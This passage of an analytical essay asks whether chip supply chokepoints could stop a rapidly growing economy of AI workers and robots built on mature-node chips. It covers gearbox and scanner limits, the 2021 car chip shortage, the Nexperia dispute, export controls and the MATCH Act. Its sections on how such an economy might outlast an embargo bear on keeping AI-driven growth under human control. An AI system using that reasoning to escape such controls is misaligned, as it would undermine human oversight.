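The items that remain at mature nodes add up to anywhere from months to a year or two, about the same as the construction time already counted above. They delay each fab but don't limit how many an economy can build at once. The supply of EUV machines does limit that. Going back to 28 nm removes this constraint, but a shortage of immersion scanners could replace it.

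The engineer calls the 20 to 30 percent speed-up a guess, and the estimate starts from a growth rate that reflects how many chips customers now order. If buyers wanted eight times as many, chipmakers would invest far more than they do now. In their April 2026 survey of robot production for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière found much faster growth where demand jumped suddenly. American output of fighter planes grew by 25 percent a year before the Second World War and by 180 percent a year during it. Synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing. Both products are easier to make than chips, but the examples suggest that growth in normal times is a poor guide to how fast an industry can grow.

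The engineer's forecast and Binder's could both be right, because they cover different periods. Growth of 9 percent a year raises chip output by 30 percent in three years, and fabs ordered today would barely be open by then. Binder's rate assumes that an economy has already built enough fabs and toolmakers. They still disagree about whether toolmakers can multiply as fast as other factories, and neither has worked that out.

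Binder is less confident about chips than his tables might suggest. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he finds that a solar grid could double in weeks, but writes that vehicles, robots and silicon chips need much longer supply chains and could plausibly limit growth more than energy does. He also finds them harder to reason about from basic physics. His own figures support the concern about chips, since a plant for silicon power switches, which are among the simplest chips, has to run for 151 days before it has processed as much energy as went into building it, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell. Such delays matter most to an economy meant to double every month, because one that doubles every year or two has much more time to wait for fabs.

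Whether anyone would build such an economy is a separate matter. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about the series. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it on a forum, thinks Binder has shown that very fast growth is possible but has shown very little about how likely it is.

### Gears may run out before chips

Chips may not be the first part to run short. Denain and Rivière compared how many of each part a humanoid needs with how many the world now makes, and calculated how many humanoids a year each part would allow if robots took the entire supply.

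| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gearboxes | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The tightest limit is the supply of precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, and each humanoid needs six. That is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 16,000 built in 2025. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three or more times as many gearboxes.

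The supply of motion controllers, the circuit boards that run the motors, is enough for more than seven times as many robots as the supply of gearboxes. The chips on those boards are even more plentiful. If the world makes a trillion chips a year and a humanoid needs 1,500, that output would be enough for about 670 million humanoids, though not all the chips would be the right kinds.

These limits don't include the AI computers, and an economy without leading-edge chips would have to make its own. Ten million robots working day and night would do the work of 40 million people. At Carlsmith's central estimate, their computing would take about 670,000 wafers of 28 nm chips, which one large fab could make in 17 months.

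Gearbox production is much easier to expand than chip production, however. Gearbox makers work to thousandths of a millimetre rather than millionths, and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think that a sudden jump in demand could raise gearbox output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They also estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so the gearbox shortage could ease around when the first new fabs opened.

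Their survey assumes that people run the factories and covers only the first few years. A machine economy that started at 10 million new robots a year and doubled its output every year would be making 640 million a year after six more doublings. At 1,500 chips per robot, it would need nearly as many chips as all the world's chip plants now make. Gears would probably limit the first few doublings, and chips would probably limit the later ones unless the economy had started building chip plants years earlier.

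## Judge how strong the remaining chokepoint is

Someone who wants to stop a machine economy that runs on mature chips could cut off the finished chips, the contract fabs that make them, the tools in those fabs, or the materials the fabs use up. How well any of these works depends on four things:

1. Number of suppliers. How many firms, in how many countries, would have to refuse?
2. Time to replace them. How long would the customer need to find or build another source?
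3. Effect on running plants. Does the cut-off stop plants that already work, or only prevent new ones?
4. Visibility. Can outsiders tell that someone is adding capacity, and what it is for?

The replacement times in this table are rough estimates for a customer with plenty of money and engineers.

| What is cut off | Suppliers | Time to replace | What stops | New capacity visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
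| Leading-edge chips | 3 firms, mainly TSMC | 5 years or more | Assembly of new AI computers | Yes |
| Mature chips | Dozens of firms | Weeks to 2 years | Assembly of new machines | Partly |
| Leading-edge fabs | About a dozen sites | 5 years or more | The customer's own chip designs | Yes |
| Mature fabs | Hundreds of sites | 6 months to 3 years | The customer's own chip designs | The building, but not its purpose |
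| Leading-edge tools | 1 maker of EUV scanners | 10 years or more | New fabs at once, running ones probably within months | Yes |
| 28 nm tools | 2 makers of immersion scanners, plus a Chinese newcomer | 5–10 years | New fabs at once, running ones over years | Mostly |
| 180 nm tools | 4 scanner makers, plus used machines | 1–5 years | Some new fabs; few running ones | Hardly |
| Leading-edge materials | A few makers of EUV resist, mostly Japanese | Several years | Running fabs within about a year | No |
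| Mature materials | 5 main makers of 193 nm resist; more for 248 nm | 1 year to several | Running fabs within about a year | No |

### Who makes mature chips

Several hundred fabs worldwide process 200 mm or 300 mm wafers, and most of them make mature chips. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make logic chips with EUV at only about a dozen sites.

China's share of mature-node capacity is growing, but forecasts differ on how fast. TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* reports a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that China's share will rise from 29 percent in 2023 to 33 percent in 2027 while Taiwan's falls from 49 to 42 percent, which would leave about a quarter for everyone else. Another TrendForce forecast, in I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*, puts China's share at 39 percent by 2027.

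The figures for 28 nm are much further apart. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips. Liang's *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* gives less than half that share for foundries, the plants that make chips to other companies' designs. The higher figure may be a share of growth, since I-Connect007 reports that Chinese foundries account for nearly 70 percent of the expansion in mature 300 mm capacity.

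Foundry figures also leave out companies such as Texas Instruments, Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Renesas, which make many motor and power chips in their own fabs. So the supply of the chips a robot needs most is less concentrated than these shares suggest.

A sudden loss of capacity would still cut output sharply, because the remaining plants have little to spare. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026) forecasts that the ten largest foundries will run their 200 mm lines at nearly 90 percent of capacity in 2026, and reports that TSMC plans to reduce its mature 300 mm capacity. Suppose the world can make 100 units of mature chips and makes 90. If a third of the capacity disappears, the remaining plants can make at most 67 units, so output falls by about a quarter until someone builds more capacity.

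### The car shortage of 2021

When car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, carmakers cancelled chip orders, and chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the fabs were full. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to fabs in Texas, and on 19 March a fire damaged a Renesas plant in Japan that made microcontrollers for cars.

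Most of the missing chips were made on mature or older processes. In a survey published in January 2022, the US Commerce Department reported shortages of microcontrollers made at 40 to 250 nm and analogue chips made at 40 to 800 nm. The typical buyer's stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue, although many of the missing chips cost a few dollars or less.

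The first relief came from existing plants. Renesas restarted the damaged line in about a month and restored full output in about three. TSMC said it would make 60 percent more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020, mostly by moving capacity from other products. New fabs took two to three years, and some car chips stayed scarce into 2023.

After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota required suppliers to stockpile two to six months' worth of chips. It avoided most of the cuts that other carmakers made in early 2021, but had to cut its planned output for September by 40 percent.

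### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips. Many of these parts, such as the power transistors in a robot's motor drives, have no logic node. In December 2024, the United States put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on its Entity List, which subjects companies to export restrictions. According to S&P Global (2025), an American rule of 29 September 2025 extended these restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies, including Nexperia.

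The next day, the Dutch government invoked a rarely used emergency law that let it block harmful decisions at Nexperia for up to a year. The ministry told the BBC that this was not a takeover (*Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*). China responded within days, and NL Times reports that from 4 October, Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary could not export certain products. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but packages most of its chips in China, where its Dongguan plant can make more than 50 billion a year.

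Later that month, wafer shipments to Dongguan stopped too. The head office said the Chinese unit had refused to pay for them, according to European Interest's *Power struggle over chipmaker Nexperia a threat to global auto production*. This left the European half of the company unable to package its wafers and the Chinese half's packaging plant short of them.

Verdict reports that Honda temporarily stopped several plants, the German parts maker ZF Friedrichshafen reduced output, and Volkswagen looked for other suppliers. Honda expected to build about 110,000 fewer vehicles. Bosch, a major customer, reportedly transported wafers from Europe to China itself, which was too expensive to continue for long.

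Political decisions ended the emergency sooner than substitutes could have. China began to allow exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that the shortage eased after both governments reversed their moves.

But the company stayed split. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that an Amsterdam court had separately suspended the chief executive and placed almost all the shares with a trustee. The same court issued further orders in November 2026, which Wingtech says have no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. Dutch courts can decide who legally controls the company, but they cannot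 control its operations in Dongguan.

The Chinese unit looked for other wafers. Its chief executive, John Chang, claims in ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026) that the unit now has a local supply chain for its whole range, and that delivery times for some parts have fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6. The unit has an interest in looking independent, and it is still moving existing products to the new supply. But it seems to have replaced much of its European supply in about a year, with help from Chinese fabs that were already running.

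### Why these cases say little about a lasting block

In both cases, missing parts worth a few cents or a few dollars stopped the assembly of products worth tens of thousands. Other companies could make similar parts, but that didn't help much, because a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it, and the other suppliers may have no spare capacity. A machine economy that kept small stocks would be just as vulnerable.

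Neither case tests a block that lasts for years. The fabs could still buy tools and materials, the buyers were unprepared, and the governments in the Nexperia dispute wanted chip shipments to resume. A machine economy that expected an embargo could hold larger stocks of chips and design its circuit boards to accept parts from several makers. By the time those stocks ran out, its suppliers might have found new fabs, as Nexperia's Chinese unit did. A lasting block would have to cut off the tools and materials the machine economy needs to run or build fabs.

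Japan's restrictions on South Korea suggest that cutting off materials is also difficult. In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on EUV photoresist, very pure hydrogen fluoride and a special plastic film. Korean chipmakers found some resist in Belgium, Korean chemical firms made more hydrogen fluoride, and no major fab shut down. But Japan still granted some licences, so this was a weaker test than a complete embargo. A fab that lost its supply of 193 nm resist would have to stop within about a year, once its stock spoiled.

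### Scanners already in place

The supply of chipmaking tools is much more concentrated than the supply of chips. A 28 nm fab needs 193 nm immersion scanners, and ASML sells nearly all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts ASML's share at 98.7 percent, or roughly 130 machines a year, while the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) puts it at 90 percent. Nikon sells most of the rest. China's Aishengna planned five machines for 2026, though TrendForce (2026) cites a later report of 12 by the end of the year.

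The strongest argument against calling the mature-node chokepoint weak is that hundreds of fabs don't help a newcomer much if two companies make the machine that every new 28 nm fab needs. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified lithography as the key constraint on China at 45 nm and below, and noted that only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential equipment, which was still almost true seven years later.

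But a country that already has scanners is in a very different position. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of 340 or more DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than double the number in late 2023. If these are all immersion scanners and a tenth of them print 28 nm accelerators at the modest speed assumed earlier for a Chinese scanner, those 34 could support about 167,000 wafers a month. At Carlsmith's central estimate, that is enough to make processors for 10 million AI workers a month. An economy that started with 10 million workers and doubled every year wouldn't outgrow that supply until its fifth year. Scanners would not be the first constraint, but other tools, memory or packaging might run short sooner.

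Nick Brown, co-founder of a technology policy think tank, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. He calculates that even if China used its present scanners only for AI chips, its output through 2035 would be only about a tenth of America's. That gap matters in a race between the two countries, but a machine economy doesn't need to match anyone's production, and a tenth of America's might be more than enough to start one.

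Brown also doubts that China can make enough scanners good enough for AI chips before the 2030s. He means chips of about 7 nm, whose finest layers need several very accurately aligned exposures. A scanner that prints each 28 nm layer in a single exposure can be considerably worse, so China could pass the test for a mature-node economy some years earlier.

### How long scanners run without their maker

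If ASML stopped servicing its scanners in China, they would fail gradually. The American Enterprise Institute says immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site. An earlier article, ChinaTalk's *Lithography*, says scanners can often run for months without maintenance and much longer without spare parts, but that every scanner eventually becomes useless without them.

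How quickly a fleet shrinks depends heavily on salvage. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the scanners fail each year because of parts that only ASML supplies. If no one can repair them, the working fleet halves in about three years. If each scrapped scanner provides parts to repair three others, the fleet shrinks by only 5 percent a year and takes about 14 years to halve. Salvage works less well if the same part fails in every machine.

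Chinese fabs already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Its article *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that current rules allow ASML to do basic maintenance in China but not major upgrades. A lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects that if ASML had to leave altogether, Aishengna would hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

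Older fabs are much less vulnerable to a supply cutoff. Powers (2023), writing for ASML, reported that about 1,800 machines from its PAS 5500 series, or 95 percent of all those made, were still in use. ASML introduced the series in 1991, and its later models can print 180 nm chips. With so many machines in so many fabs, buyers can find used scanners and spare parts even if ASML refuses to sell.

EUV scanners are probably far more sensitive to a service cut-off, because few engineers outside ASML know how to repair them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML can also disable them remotely.

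### What an outsider can see

A 28 nm fab is hard to hide because it is a multibillion-dollar building and ASML knows where it sent the scanners inside. But it is easy to mistake for an ordinary factory from its power use. A 28 nm fab that makes 40,000 wafers a month uses about 36 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories, while a 3 nm fab with the same output would use about 110 megawatts.

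Satellites and sales records don't show what a fab is printing. The same 28 nm line can make chips for washing machines one month and AI accelerators two months later. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, told Congress that Chinese companies buy scanners for legacy production and then store them or move them to more advanced lines. In 2023 a trade group for American chipmakers warned that Huawei was building fabs under other companies' names. Outsiders learned of the plants, but the equipment sellers may not have known that the real customer was Huawei.

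Finding a 28 nm accelerator programme would probably require inspectors inside the fab, or at the plants that package and test the chips. Inspectors looking for leading-edge chips can start with about a dozen sites.

### What the controls cover

Governments have deliberately left mature chips mostly unrestricted. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* lists the existing controls. The United States restricts certain equipment for advanced logic and memory chips and applies stricter rules to particular Chinese companies. The Netherlands bans exports of EUV scanners to China and requires licences for its more advanced immersion scanners. Japan has controlled 23 categories of advanced chipmaking equipment since July 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation says the Dutch still allow certain Chinese firms to buy one immersion model, the NXT:1980i, for legacy chips.

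The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would change this. It is meant to stop China from making chips of about 7 nm, but the immersion scanners used for those chips also print 28 nm chips. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, says the bill would prohibit sales of these scanners anywhere in a "country of concern" for both advanced and legacy chips. It would also cut off equipment, servicing and technical support for all plants run by five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and Huawei.

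The bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules, with a possible 90-day extension. After that, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines. It could apply them to ASML's machines because their light sources come from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California.

In early December 2026 the MATCH Act was still a bill, and Congress was deciding whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, quotes the Dutch foreign minister as saying in Beijing that his government was focused on making sure the Act did not pass.

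Even if the countrywide ban passes, it would leave a gap for the oldest chips. It names at least immersion lithography and cryogenic etching equipment, but neither a 65 nm nor a 180 nm logic fab needs these tools. A Chinese company outside the five named groups could therefore probably still buy dry scanners. The Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts (2026) defines chokepoint equipment as machines that adversaries can't make themselves. If Aishengna succeeds, immersion scanners will fit that definition less and less well.

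American trade measures target mature chips, but they don't limit who can make them. Imports of Chinese chips already face a 50 percent tariff. A second tariff starts at zero and rises on 23 June 2027 to a rate not yet announced (Thompson Hine, *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation*, 2026). It results from an investigation of mature chips under President Biden (Zawya, *US delays announcement of China chip tariffs until 2027*). The tariffs encourage companies to build mature-node fabs outside China, which makes the United States less dependent on China but also gives a machine economy more places to buy chips.

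### Limits on AI chips

Present American controls on AI chips would probably miss a 28 nm accelerator. Under rules in effect since late 2023, the main measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and some dense chips need one at scores as low as 1,600. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip, scores 92 × 8 = 736. The density rule counts only silicon with non-flat transistors, and 28 nm chips have flat ones. A 2025 rule for foundries presumes that a logic chip is a restricted AI chip only if it is made on a process of about 16 nm or below.

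At least one proposed international agreement would cover chips made on older nodes too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft in November 2025 that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s. Measured by 8-bit arithmetic, that is about 350 first-generation TPUs, or enough for 140 workers at Carlsmith's central estimate. The limit would cover the server room of even a medium-sized robot factory.

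A treaty covering 28 nm chips would be much harder to enforce than to write, because inspectors would have to watch the fabs that make them as well as the newest ones. It also wouldn't cover the microcontrollers, gate drivers and power transistors in the robots. Covering those would mean regulating parts that go into almost every car and washing machine.

### Who could use the lever

The claim that the chokepoint is "much weaker" at mature nodes is right about finished chips, existing fabs, and new 180 nm fabs. It is mostly wrong about new 28 nm fabs, at least until Chinese immersion scanners work in volume production. The strength of the chokepoint depends on which governments would have to refuse to sell new scanners.

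| Fab | Where a buyer could get scanners | Governments that would have to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | ASML | The Netherlands alone |
| 28 nm | ASML, Nikon, perhaps Aishengna | The Netherlands and Japan, and perhaps soon China |
| 180 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon, SMEE, owners of used machines | The Netherlands, Japan, China and every country with machines to spare |

An embargo is easiest to impose on a group without a state behind it or a small country without fabs. If the big chipmaking countries all agreed, they could refuse to sell it scanners, resist and finished chips. The ban on chips would be the hardest to enforce, because smugglers can move a few tonnes of chips far more easily than a scanner.

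The chokepoint is weaker against China, and using it weakens it further. China already has several hundred scanners, and its fabs are buying more of their equipment at home. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese toolmakers had less than 10 percent of their home market in 2021 and more than 25 percent in 2026. ASML's finance chief argued that further restrictions would speed up this shift. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's supporters, replies in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) that China will use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out anyway. Both may be right, in which case the restrictions would slow China for some years but end its dependence on foreign tools sooner.

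China could also retaliate. IO+ says critics expect China to limit exports of raw materials, and that in 2026 it adopted decrees threatening penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. In the Nexperia dispute, China took four days to retaliate.

Nobody has much leverage to stop the United States and its allies from building such an economy together. China could withhold chips and raw materials for a while, but the allies have their own mature fabs and make the lithography scanners. If an American company built one against its government's wishes, the government could send police to the factory or cut off its electricity, so it wouldn't need a chokepoint in the chip supply.
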